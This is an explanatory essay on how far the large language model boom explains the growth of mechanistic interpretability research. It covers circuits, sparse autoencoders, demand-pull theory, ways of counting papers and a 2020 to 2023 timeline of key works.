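# How far the large language model boom explains the growth of mechanistic interpretability research

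## The question and the rival explanations

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network from its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes for each input. Only a handful of papers fitted this description in 2020, but by 2025 the subject had a regular place at the main machine-learning conferences.

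Large language models became famous over the same years. A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, which could translate, do sums or answer questions after seeing a few examples in its input, with no retraining. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone with a web browser talk to a model from the same family. The language-model boom is the rise since 2020 in research on, use of and investment in such models, with these two dates as its markers.

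The large language model boom may have caused interpretability research to grow because people saw what the models could do and wanted to know how they did it. But research fields also grow when their tools get cheaper or somebody finds a method that works, and that kind of growth could have coincided with the boom without owing much to it. To say that the boom explains the growth is to claim that the field would be smaller without it. Nobody can observe how much smaller, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence, and which evidence is worth collecting depends on the competing explanations.

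### Circuits, features and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability as a whole is older and wider than its mechanistic branch. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide it into three threads: building models simple enough to read, explaining why a model made one particular decision, and finding out how a model solves a whole class of problems, which is where they place mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the name. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, he wanted to set his work apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's output and leave its inner workings alone. (Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings of "mechanistic" in current use, which becomes a problem as soon as anyone tries to count papers.)

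The standard small example is the induction head. Suppose a model receives the tokens A B A and has to predict what comes next. A sensible guess is B, since B followed A last time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, arrives at that guess. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position and adds to it layer by layer. Its attention heads are components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Two of them do the work here:

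1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the token just before. The numbers at B now encode, in effect, "A came before me".
2. At the final A, a head in a later layer searches the sequence for a position carrying that mark, and finds B.
3. The later head, which is the induction head proper, copies B forward and raises its score as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, so the model is not looking up common phrases in a memorised table. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the same pair of heads makes "sat on the mat" more likely. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers, and Olsson's team found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

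The pair is a circuit, a group of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable behaviour. A description of a circuit could be wrong, so researchers test it by intervening, for instance by switching a head off and measuring what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times across 34 transformers. They examined whether induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, and rated their evidence for this as strong and causal in small models made only of attention layers, but correlational in large models. Throughout the field, evidence is similarly weaker for the models people use than for toy models.

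A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Most artificial neurons don't stand for just one feature. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading a network neuron by neuron gives confusing results.

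A sparse autoencoder is one attempt to sort out the muddle. It is a small network trained to split a model's activations into many features, of which few are active at once. Write x for the list of activations at one position. The autoencoder approximates it as a weighted sum of fixed directions,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a direction, each f is zero or positive and measures how active that feature is, b is a constant, and n is usually much larger than the number of activations in x. In the basic version, training adjusts the autoencoder to keep down the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ). The penalty pushes most of the f's to zero. A researcher can then collect the texts on which one feature is most active and try to say what they have in common. Whether the model actually uses that feature is a further question, and as Saphra and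 Wiegreffe point out, answering it takes expensive causal tests of the kind that Olsson's team ran on heads.

### Demand pull and technology push

Economists spent decades on the similar question of whether inventions appear because people want them ("demand pull") or because science and engineering have made them possible ("technology push"). *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion* (Thirtle and Ruttan, 1986) describes demand pull as a chain in which people's demand for goods leads producers to want better products and processes, and therefore inventive work and the scientific knowledge it draws on. In the technology-push view, knowledge advances independently of what people want and makes invention cheaper, so more invention occurs at the same level of demand.

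Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for demand in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He assumed that the ability to invent is widespread, that people use it where it is profitable, and that bigger markets therefore attract more of it. To test this, he counted patents on capital goods (machinery and equipment) by the industry that would use them and compared the counts with each industry's investment. Scherer (1982) reports in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* that the r² was between 0.85 and 0.92 across up to 23 industries, for various periods between 1936 and 1950. (The r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation to another accounts for.) When Schmookler sorted a different set of patents by the industry that produced the invention and compared them with that industry's sales, the r² was only about 0.43. He interpreted this to mean that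 technical knowledge largely determines who does the inventing, while demand determines what they invent for.

These correlations are very high, and Scherer's later data only partly confirmed them. Scherer assembled 15,112 patents from 443 large American corporations and had four students read every specification. Across 245 manufacturing industries, the r² between investment and capital-goods inventions was 0.54. The r² between inventions of new materials and the using industry's purchases or value added was always below 0.20. Scherer then turned to the industries that produced the inventions. Their sales alone gave an r² of 0.24, which rose to 0.81 when he also sorted the industries into seven groups by the richness of their technical knowledge. He concluded that an explanation needs both demand and technological opportunity. A convenient sample can therefore show a near-perfect fit to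 demand while a large supply effect goes unmeasured, and an r² alone does not measure cause.

Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) made a more basic objection in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. They re-examined the studies that policymakers were citing for demand pull and found that the working definition of "demand factors" was broad enough to include influences that belonged elsewhere. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, describe the error as confusing the endless supply of human wants with market demand. Somebody always wants a better product, so if that counts as demand, every successful innovation is demand-led and the theory cannot be proved wrong. For example, in a 1969 survey by Myers and Marquis, which Chidamber and Kon also review, market factors were the primary factor in 45 per cent of innovations, manufacturing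 factors in 30 per cent and a technical opportunity in 21 per cent. Myers and Marquis added the manufacturing cases to the market ones and reported that three-quarters of innovations responded to demand.

Mowery and Rosenberg's stricter standard required evidence that the demand curve had shifted, meaning that people wanted more of the thing than before at the same price.

Supply-side explanations can be stretched just as badly. Chidamber and Kon cite a 1972 British study by Langrish and colleagues, which observed that manufacturing depends on electricity, so technology push is in some sense always present. By the same reasoning, interpretability research on language models requires language models, but that doesn't explain why the research grew. Rosenberg, quoted by Thirtle and Ruttan, therefore set conditions for supply-side explanations too. Knowledge must advance at least partly independently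 of economic need, this must affect the direction and timing of invention, and the costs of invention must differ between industries as a result. For interpretability, that would roughly mean that methods arrive in an order set by their difficulty, and that this order determines what researchers study and when.

The answer can also depend on the period studied. In the 1960s HINDSIGHT, a study for the American defence department, traced 20 weapons systems back over 20 years and found that military need had motivated most of the research behind them. A rival study, TRACES, looked much further back and found a far larger role for basic science. The balance can also shift as an industry ages. Kim and Lee modelled the world market for DRAM memory chips and found that technology push was stronger in the early stages and demand pull gained later. A single answer for interpretability from 2020 to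 2025 could therefore hide a difference between the earlier and later years.

In this case, a demand-side driver is anything that makes more people want, or pay for, an understanding of language models. A supply-side driver is anything that makes the research easier or more productive, such as downloadable models, software, training or a successful method. By Mowery and Rosenberg's standard, an event worked through demand if it would still have led to more research had the difficulty of the research stayed the same.

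Some events will pass the tests for both demand and supply. When a company publishes a model's weights, the download makes research easier and the publicity makes people curious. The boom can work through either channel. If it helped interpretability only by making more models freely available, it would have caused the field's growth without any rise in demand for understanding. Kline and Rosenberg describe a similar case of one industry stimulating another in *An Overview of Innovation*. The rise of the car strongly stimulated new methods of refining petroleum, but the petroleum industry was decades older than the car and had been selling lamp oil. Similarly, mechanistic interpretability researchers found their first circuits in image models, before they turned to language models.

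### Three kinds of demand

Since "demand" is the word that did the damage in the older debate, it helps to split it into curiosity, need and money.

The curiosity explanation is that researchers were drawn to study a striking new kind of model. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and Olsson and colleagues remark that such behaviour reopens old questions about whether a model can be said to reason or understand anything. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe many researchers moving into language research as excitement grew over GPT-3 and its successors. Sharkey and colleagues name GPT-3, alongside an image model from 2015, as an inspiration for the mechanistic thread of interpretability research. This explanation requires only that researchers had seen the model, not that the public had, so the effect should begin soon after May 2020.

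Deploying language models creates a need to understand them. Once hospitals, banks or schools rely on a model, people want to know when it will fail and whether to trust it, and a regulator may insist on an answer. Rai and colleagues link concern about safety and reliability to the growing use of language models in real applications. ChatGPT's release is the natural marker for this demand, but the demand began earlier. Olsson and colleagues cited "increasing real world use" as a reason for their work in March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT came out.

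Money and jobs can draw in people who feel neither curiosity nor need. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention students looking for advisers, funders looking for grant recipients, and free pizza. The influence of money is also the hardest to classify. A grant that pays for an explanation of a model is demand, but if the same funder pays for a training course, the effect is on supply. The boom may not have influenced a funder who was already worried about AI before GPT-3 existed. Money can also encourage researchers to relabel work as mechanistic interpretability when it would earlier have gone under another name, which raises the count without any increase in research.

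### The rivals and what they predict

Four other explanations compete with demand from the boom. The easier-supply explanation is that the field grew because models, software and training became available to people who previously could not have done the work. The breakthrough explanation is that one successful method, usually identified as sparse autoencoders, gave researchers something to copy and extend. A third is that concern about the dangers of advanced AI, which predates the boom, would have produced much of this research anyway. The fourth is that growth feeds itself, because each new researcher trains students, writes tools and leaves open problems for others to work on.

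Self-feeding growth is easily mistaken for a response to an outside event. Suppose a field publishes 5 papers in 2020 and doubles its output every year for no outside reason. It publishes 10 in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 160 in 2025. Of its 315 papers, 280 appear from 2023 onwards, which on a bar chart looks like a large response to ChatGPT's release in 2022, even though the growth rate never changed.

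The table lists what each explanation predicts if it is the main one. The timing column allows for publication lag, the time from the start of a piece of research to its appearance in a dated record. The comparison fields include NLP interpretability and analysis, the older tradition in natural language processing of studying how language models behave and what they represent.

| Main cause | Timing | Comparison fields | Entrants | Models studied |
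|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand from the boom | Growth speeds up after GPT-3, ChatGPT or both | NLP interpretability speeds up too; interpretability of image models much less | People who give language models, their use or the new jobs as their reason | The models in wide use, or the nearest stand-ins |
| Easier supply | Growth follows releases of models, software and courses | Other fields that use the same models and tools also grow | Students and others without large computing budgets | Whatever is free to download and small enough to run |
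| A breakthrough method | Growth jumps after one result | Neighbouring fields that cannot use the method stay flat | Researchers who take up that method | Any model on which the method works, including image models |
| Earlier safety concern | Growth starts before GPT-3 and does not bend at the marker dates | Other AI safety research grows alongside | People who already held the concern | Models that seem informative about future risks, toy models included |
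| Self-feeding growth | A steady percentage each year | Each field grows at its own rate, whatever the others do | Students and collaborators of people already in the field | The models that the early groups used |

Several explanations in the table are harder to separate than they look. Language models are widely used, and many are free to download, so a count of papers by model may not distinguish demand from supply. Safety concerns are also hard to separate from the boom. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many newcomers came because of arguments that language models in particular posed an existential risk, so their reason combined an old worry with the new models. The sparse-autoencoder results that prompted a run of follow-up papers came out in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT, so a rise in 2024 would fit either as the cause.

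## Deciding which papers to count

Estimates of how fast mechanistic interpretability grew depend heavily on which papers are counted as part of it. The name is little help in deciding, because Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings of it, two concerning what a paper does and two concerning the community it comes from.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

In its narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, so a paper has to show that some intermediate step helps to produce the output. Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads qualifies because they switched heads off. Some researchers also require a complete causal chain from input to output. The induction heads work fails this stricter test because it doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most early work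 in the field fails it too.

The broad technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability" covers any research that describes a model's internals, with or without a causal test. For example, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) found that some attention heads in BERT, a Google language model, attend to words in patterns that correlate with grammatical structure. The paper counts under this sense even though the correlation doesn't show that the model uses those heads to handle grammar.

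The narrow cultural sense classifies papers by who wrote them. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They assign it to the older tradition if its lead authors have close ties to the interpretability researchers around the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences. The sparse-autoencoder results that Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic posted in 2023 count as mechanistic in this sense, regardless of how strong their causal evidence is.

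Sorting papers by community can separate a method from the paper that made it popular. In activation patching, a researcher saves a model's activations on a clean input, then runs the model on a corrupted input that spoils the answer. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run with a few of the saved activations put back. If the right answer returns, the components that produced those activations matter. Meng and colleagues (2022) used this to locate facts inside a language model, then edited those facts with a method called ROME. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the mechanistic community, credited activation patching to their paper in his 2022 guide to the field. As Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, he classed activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME.

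In its broad cultural sense, "mechanistic interpretability" covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. This includes even LIME, a 2016 method that doesn't look inside the network. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results.

| Paper | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
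|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meng and colleagues, ROME | Yes | Yes | No, on Nanda's classification | Yes |
| Bricken and colleagues, sparse autoencoders | Depends on the causal tests required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clark and colleagues, attention in BERT | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME | No | No | No | Yes |

Between two and five of these papers count, depending on the definition. The cultural definitions are a poor basis for testing whether the language-model boom made research grow. The narrow one measures the size of a social group, so the count can rise just because researchers change colleagues. The broad one includes NLP interpretability and analysis, so there is no neighbouring field left for comparison. A technical definition avoids both problems, but it requires checking what work each paper reports.

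### Four ways of counting

Every counting rule misses some papers that belong and lets in some that don't. Recall is the share of relevant papers that a rule finds. Precision is the share of the papers it finds that are relevant. If there are T relevant papers, the rule finds T × recall of them, and its total count, with the mistakes included, is

count = T × recall ÷ precision.

The measured growth between two years equals the true growth multiplied by any change in recall and divided by any change in precision. A rule can therefore make many errors and still give the right growth rate, as long as its recall and precision stay the same. Suppose the number of relevant papers doubles from 100 to 200. A rule with perfect precision and a recall of 42 per cent finds 42 papers and then 84, which is also a doubling. But if recall rises to 63 per cent by the second year, the rule finds 126 papers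 that year, and the field appears to have tripled.

#### Keyword search

The easiest rule is to search a database for the field's name. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" on 17 April 2025 and found 24 papers. The papers were on topic, but there were far too few. For comparison, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven papers from 2024 alone that follow up on the sparse-autoencoder results of Bricken and colleagues.

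Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call this problem "exclusion". Many researchers do the work without using the name, perhaps without knowing it, and the databases don't list blogs and forums. In the medical database PubMed, the same phrase had the opposite problem, "broadness". Biologists, physicists and engineers have long spoken of mechanistic explanations, so the search returned papers such as one combining machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain tumour. Adding "neural networks" to the phrase made the search too narrow again. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka settled on adding "machine learning" and plotted the results from a third database, Scopus, because sorting the PubMed hits would have meant reading them.

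Their yearly figures show how fragile such counts are. For the bare phrase in the Web of Science, they report 23 publications in 2024, 9 in 2023 and 3 in 2022. These add up to 35, but the April search had returned 24 in total. They do not explain the gap, though they ran some of their other searches three weeks later and the settings may have differed. When they searched for "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning", they found five publications for 2024.

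A phrase search also misses work of the same kind from before 2020, when Olah first used the name publicly. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka did find isolated hits from 2010 onwards for the phrase with "machine learning" added. Those from before 2020 presumably use the words in another sense, so they give a rough measure of how many false hits the search produces in a normal year.

A longer list of keywords finds more papers but also more false hits. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of alignment research in NLP, searched 37,260 abstracts and kept those that matched at least two of its keywords. Annotators then read 790 titles and abstracts and judged that 497 of them (63 per cent) were about alignment. The keywords alone would have inflated the count by more than half. Vocabulary also differs between conferences, as Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) acknowledge in *Topical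 Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, which counts keywords at five of them.

#### Conference track

Authors submitting to a large conference choose the track that suits their paper. Counting the papers in a track avoids having to classify them, and experts in the subject have at least looked at each one. But the main NLP conferences have had an interpretability track only since 2020, and it covers far more than mechanistic work.

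The organisers also keep renaming, splitting and merging their tracks. For *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) sorted the tracks by hand into 27 consistent categories and counted a 2023 track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as interpretability. This is defensible, but if that track included papers about building language models, precision fell in the last year of their data and their growth figure is too high. Recall is an even bigger problem for mechanistic work because, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the mechanistic community prefers general machine-learning conferences and its own workshops to the NLP venues.

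#### Classification by a language model

A language model can check every abstract against a written definition, so it can catch papers that never use the field's name. Mosbach's team trained a classifier on top of a smaller language model for scientific papers and tested it on 556 papers that two team members had labelled by hand. They reported perfect precision but a recall of only 0.42. Their figures can't all be right, because they count 50 interpretability papers in the sample and 68 errors, and a classifier with perfect precision can make errors only on those 50. They accepted the low recall because it made their estimates conservative. That holds for a growth rate only if recall stays the same from year to year, and a classifier trained on the vocabulary of certain years may well do worse on others.

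A high overall score can also hide poor performance on a small field. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) describes a system that sorted abstracts into sixteen broad topics, and its labels agreed substantially with the researchers' own in a manual check of a random sample. But if one abstract in a hundred is about mechanistic interpretability, a classifier that rejects everything is right 99 per cent of the time, so the check has to cover this field separately. The system's permanent "Other" category, which held 9.8 per cent of the abstracts, is worth copying because its growth is a sign that the categories need revising.

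*Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for interpretability research, reports that a keyword search can miss related studies, while a loose search by meaning can return papers on a similar topic that contain nothing about mechanisms. The paper instead organises the literature by object of study, application and method of analysis.

#### Hand selection

Experts who read the papers make fewer obvious mistakes than a search engine, but they usually read for purposes other than counting. For *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) searched Google Scholar and a preprint server, then screened titles and abstracts before full texts. They published their criteria in a table. For instance, papers had to concern transformers or closely related models and use methods such as circuit analysis or sparse autoencoders.

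Sawant and Krejčí's selection method is sensible for a review but useless for a count, because they deliberately favoured papers from 2025 and 2026, so their selection would show growth even if the field had not grown. Their preference for transformers also skews the result. Circuit research began with an image model that was not a transformer, and a rule that admits such work only as background will make the field look more like a product of the language-model boom than it was. Nobody else could repeat the count either, because Sawant and Krejčí describe what their search string was meant to capture but do not print it or say how many papers they included.

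### Relabelling

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that how often researchers use the name "mechanistic interpretability" has changed over time, which makes the errors of a keyword search more serious. In their account, researchers from the older NLP tradition at first complained that the mechanistic community was reinventing their methods. Many of them later adopted the term to signal that they were part of the new conversation. Work under that name had attracted students, funders and attention, and they had little to lose by using it. The switch was easy because they had already been studying individual neurons, attention heads and sparse representations for years.

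The number of papers that use the term "mechanistic interpretability" can change even when the amount of research doesn't. For example, suppose researchers publish 100 papers a year on the internals of language models, and only the number that use the term changes.

| Year | Papers on model internals | Share using the name | Keyword count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 2022 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
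| 2023 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| 2024 | 100 | 60% | 60 |

The keyword count grows twelvefold in three years and triples in the first year after ChatGPT, although the amount of research does not change. The count grows because the keyword's recall rises from 5 to 60 per cent. Real growth and relabelling can also occur together. If researchers had published 150 such papers in 2024, a keyword search would have found 90 of them, eighteen times as many as in 2021. New work would account for a factor of 1.5 and the new name for a factor of 12.

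The actual size of the effect is unknown. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the history of the two communities through papers and social-media posts, but they do not count how many researchers changed their label. Their evidence does not justify dismissing the growth as a change of name, especially since they credit the mechanistic community with much of the recent growth in interpretability.

Relabelling can also make the field's growth look smaller. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out whether they contain, say, grammatical information. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that probing is much older than mechanistic interpretability but that researchers now often class it as mechanistic. Classifying old papers by today's usage therefore gives a much larger field in 2019, and much less growth since, than going by what the authors called their work.

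### Missing forum and blog work

A count of papers can include relabelled work from outside the mechanistic community and still miss work from inside it. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely in academic papers. Some people in the alignment community opposed publication because they feared the findings would help others build dangerous AI. Others wanted more contact with academics, and the community eventually began to publish at conferences.

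Suppose that such a community completes 40 projects every year. In 2022 it turns 4 of them into conference papers and posts the rest online, and in 2024 it turns 30 into conference papers. As with relabelling, a count of conference papers would show more than sevenfold growth even though the amount of research had not changed.

This error is particularly awkward because mid-2023 is about half a year after ChatGPT's release, roughly when research prompted by ChatGPT would have started to appear at conferences. A sudden rise in conference papers in late 2023 or 2024 could therefore be a response to the boom or a belated change in where people publish. The boom might also have encouraged that change by making academics more interested in the subject, but that would still be different from causing more research.

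Some of the missing work can be added to the count. *Mechanist*, for example, collected research blogs that academic databases leave out. Forum posts range from full studies to quick speculation, so they should count only if they meet a minimum standard, such as reporting an experiment or a derivation. Most conversations in chat groups and private workshops can't be recovered. A count that includes posts will therefore still be too low for the early years and will probably overstate growth, though by less than a count based on conferences alone.

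### A recommended rule and a check

The best rule for a growth study combines the wide reach of a search with a definition based on method:

1. Count a work if its main contribution is to explain, from weights or activations, how a trained network represents something or computes it. Record separately whether the researchers intervened on the internals to test their explanation. This gives a broad series and a narrow one.
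2. Collect candidates with a deliberately wide search of conference papers, workshop papers, preprints and the main blogs and forums. The search terms should include methods as well as the name, and older terms such as "probing" and "neuron analysis" alongside "sparse autoencoder". Otherwise the search will favour recent work.
3. Have a language model classify the abstracts by the written definition. For every year, have two people check a random sample of the accepted and the rejected abstracts, and use the results to correct that year's count for precision and recall.
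4. Count each piece of work once and date it by its first public appearance, even if that was a blog post. Report the totals with and without posts.
5. Publish the search terms, the databases, the search date and the list of included works.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter definition with four requirements, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out. An explanation must concern the network itself rather than the larger system around it, refer to real entities inside the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make testable predictions. These requirements are useful for judging a finished explanation, but an abstract seldom contains enough to check all four, and a rule that requires reading the full text of thousands of papers will rarely be applied consistently.

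To check for relabelling, researchers could take abstracts from before 2020 and from recent years, ideally from a venue that has existed throughout, such as BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop that began in 2018. They would delete the words "mechanistic" and "mechanistic interpretability", along with the authors, date and venue. People who don't know the study's purpose would then sort the abstracts by whether the work intervenes on a model's internals, describes them without intervening, or studies only inputs and outputs.

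Suppose 40 per cent of the old abstracts and 42 per cent of the new ones study model internals, while the share using the term "mechanistic interpretability" has risen from zero to 30 per cent. The term's spread would then be almost entirely relabelling. But if the share that intervene on the internals had risen from 10 to 35 per cent, researchers would have changed what they do, whatever they call it. Multiplying each share by the number of papers in its period shows whether the amount of such work grew too.

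Hiding the label is difficult because an abstract that mentions induction heads or a recent model reveals roughly when it was written, and a language model may recognise a well-known paper from its training data. The people sorting the abstracts should also guess the year of each one. If they guess well, new people should sort the abstracts again, with model names and the most fashionable terms replaced by neutral descriptions.

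## Dating the start of the field against GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Dates alone can rule out some explanations, because causes come before their effects. OpenAI presented GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Research published before ChatGPT's release can't be a response to it, though it may be a response to GPT-3. Research that began well before GPT-3 was presented is unlikely to be a response to either.

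### Seven works from March 2020 to January 2023

The Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, began on 10 March 2020, eleven weeks before GPT-3. Its first article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and argued that people can read algorithms off its weights. One neuron, for example, detects cars by responding to windows at the top of a patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. The team also found neurons that detect curves. To test their account of how these neurons work, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

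GPT-3 can't have prompted this work. Olah started trying to explain neurons from their weights in 2018 and presented the main ideas in a talk in 2019. The thread also stayed with images for some time after GPT-3 came out. It ran until April 2021, and one of its later articles, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), examines the same curve detectors in the same model.

The first work of this kind on language models appeared on 22 December 2021, almost nineteen months after GPT-3. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with at most two layers, made only of attention heads. (GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLP layers, which process each position separately.) They showed that the output of a one-layer model is a sum of separate terms that can each be studied alone. Leaving out some details,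 the score that the model gives to a possible next token is

score = D(current token) + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ Hₕ(token j)

where D is the direct effect of the current token, aₕⱼ is how much attention head h pays to position j, and Hₕ is what that head contributes when it finds a given token there. The direct term can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The heads add patterns in which an earlier token changes the odds of the next one. With two layers, heads can build on each other's results, and this is where the team found induction heads.

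Meng and colleagues posted their paper on ROME, the fact-editing method, on 10 February 2022. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released in 2019. They traced factual recall to MLP layers in the middle of the network, and could make the model treat the Eiffel Tower as a landmark in Rome by changing the weights of one such layer.

The induction heads paper followed on 8 March 2022. Besides switching heads off, Olsson and colleagues tracked their models during training. The models acquired most of their ability to learn from context in a short period, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, when the induction heads also formed. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted to match.

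*Toy Models of Superposition*, from the same group at Anthropic, appeared on 14 September 2022. The researchers trained very small networks on artificial data and showed that a network can store more features than it has neurons, provided that each feature is rarely active. The features then share neurons, which is one reason single neurons are hard to interpret.

On 1 November 2022 Wang and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild*, which describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang's team attributed this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name. In February 2023 Olah added a note to the paper by Elhage and colleagues, pointing out that the analysis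 by Wang's team covers only a narrow range of text.

OpenAI released ChatGPT 29 days after that paper. The last work in the timeline, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* by Nanda and colleagues, came out on 12 January 2023. Grokking is a puzzling event in training, in which a network memorises its examples and then, much later, rather suddenly starts to get new cases right. Nanda's team studied a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w, which are multiples of 2π/113. It combines these using identities such as

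cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right remainder. The team found that this mechanism develops gradually, well before the sudden improvement.

This paper came out six weeks after ChatGPT, but Nanda and Tom Lieberum had posted the core of its analysis on the AI Alignment Forum on 15 August 2022.

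| Date | Work or release | Model studied | Possible influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2020 | Olah and colleagues, first Circuits article | InceptionV1 (images) | Neither release |
| 28 May 2020 | GPT-3 | | |
| 22 December 2021 | Elhage and colleagues, mathematical framework | Language models of up to two layers | GPT-3 |
| 10 February 2022 | Meng and colleagues, ROME | GPT-2 XL | GPT-3 |
| 8 March 2022 | Olsson and colleagues, induction heads | 34 transformers | GPT-3 |
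| 14 September 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Tiny networks, artificial data | GPT-3 |
| 1 November 2022 | Wang and colleagues, circuit in GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small | GPT-3 |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | | |
| 12 January 2023 (forum version 15 August 2022) | Nanda and colleagues, grokking | One-layer transformer, arithmetic | GPT-3 |

ChatGPT can't have started the field, because before its release researchers had already named the field, defined what a circuit is, traced one in a real language model and worked out a theory of why neurons are hard to interpret. ChatGPT could still have made the field much bigger.

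The dates are much less informative about GPT-3. Six of the seven works came after its release in June 2020, but that doesn't show that GPT-3 prompted them. None of the seven is a study of GPT-3, but that doesn't rule out its influence, because researchers outside OpenAI couldn't download its weights and would have had to study a smaller model.

*Toy Models of Superposition* grew out of research on both image models and language models. The idea of superposition came from the image work. In 2020, Olah and colleagues noticed that InceptionV1 builds a clean car detector and then, in the next layer, spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They suggested that this saves neurons, because cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition turned out to be a far bigger obstacle in language models. Elhage and colleagues had little success with MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds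 of a standard transformer's parameters, and they suspected that superposition was the cause. So the question predates GPT-3, but the decision to study language models made it urgent. A paper can therefore owe something to the language-model boom even if, like this one, it studies tiny artificial networks and uses no language data.

### The move from vision to language

In 2020, few general machine-learning researchers would have seen language as the obvious thing to study. Saphra and Wiegreffe report Saphra's count of papers at ICML 2020, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Over three times as many papers referenced CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, as referenced any of the ACL's conferences on language. The measure is rough because it counts references to a conference, not papers about images, and CVPR publishes more papers than any single NLP conference, so it would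 collect more references even if the two subjects were equally popular. But submissions closed before GPT-3 came out, so the count gives a reasonable picture of machine learning's interests just before the boom. Language was an unusual choice only in general machine learning, since NLP researchers had been running their own interpretability workshop since 2018.

Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, when he left to help found Anthropic. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said he had switched to language models "very recently". He described himself as an amateur in the area, though he and his colleagues had already reverse-engineered a couple of simple circuits.

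There are three plausible reasons for the switch: demand for understanding language models, a longer-standing worry about AI safety, and convenience. The researchers' own statements give some support to each.

#### Demand

Elhage and colleagues open their paper with the "increasingly broad real-world use" of language models, and their first example is GPT-3. They argue that these models are so open-ended that their makers and users keep discovering new abilities, some harmful, even years after training. That is a reason to study language models in particular, since an image classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels. They were writing at the time, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a similar account from memory in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that he and Olah decided on leaving OpenAI to apply interpretability to "the emerging area of language",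 and that Anthropic made this a central part of its direction.

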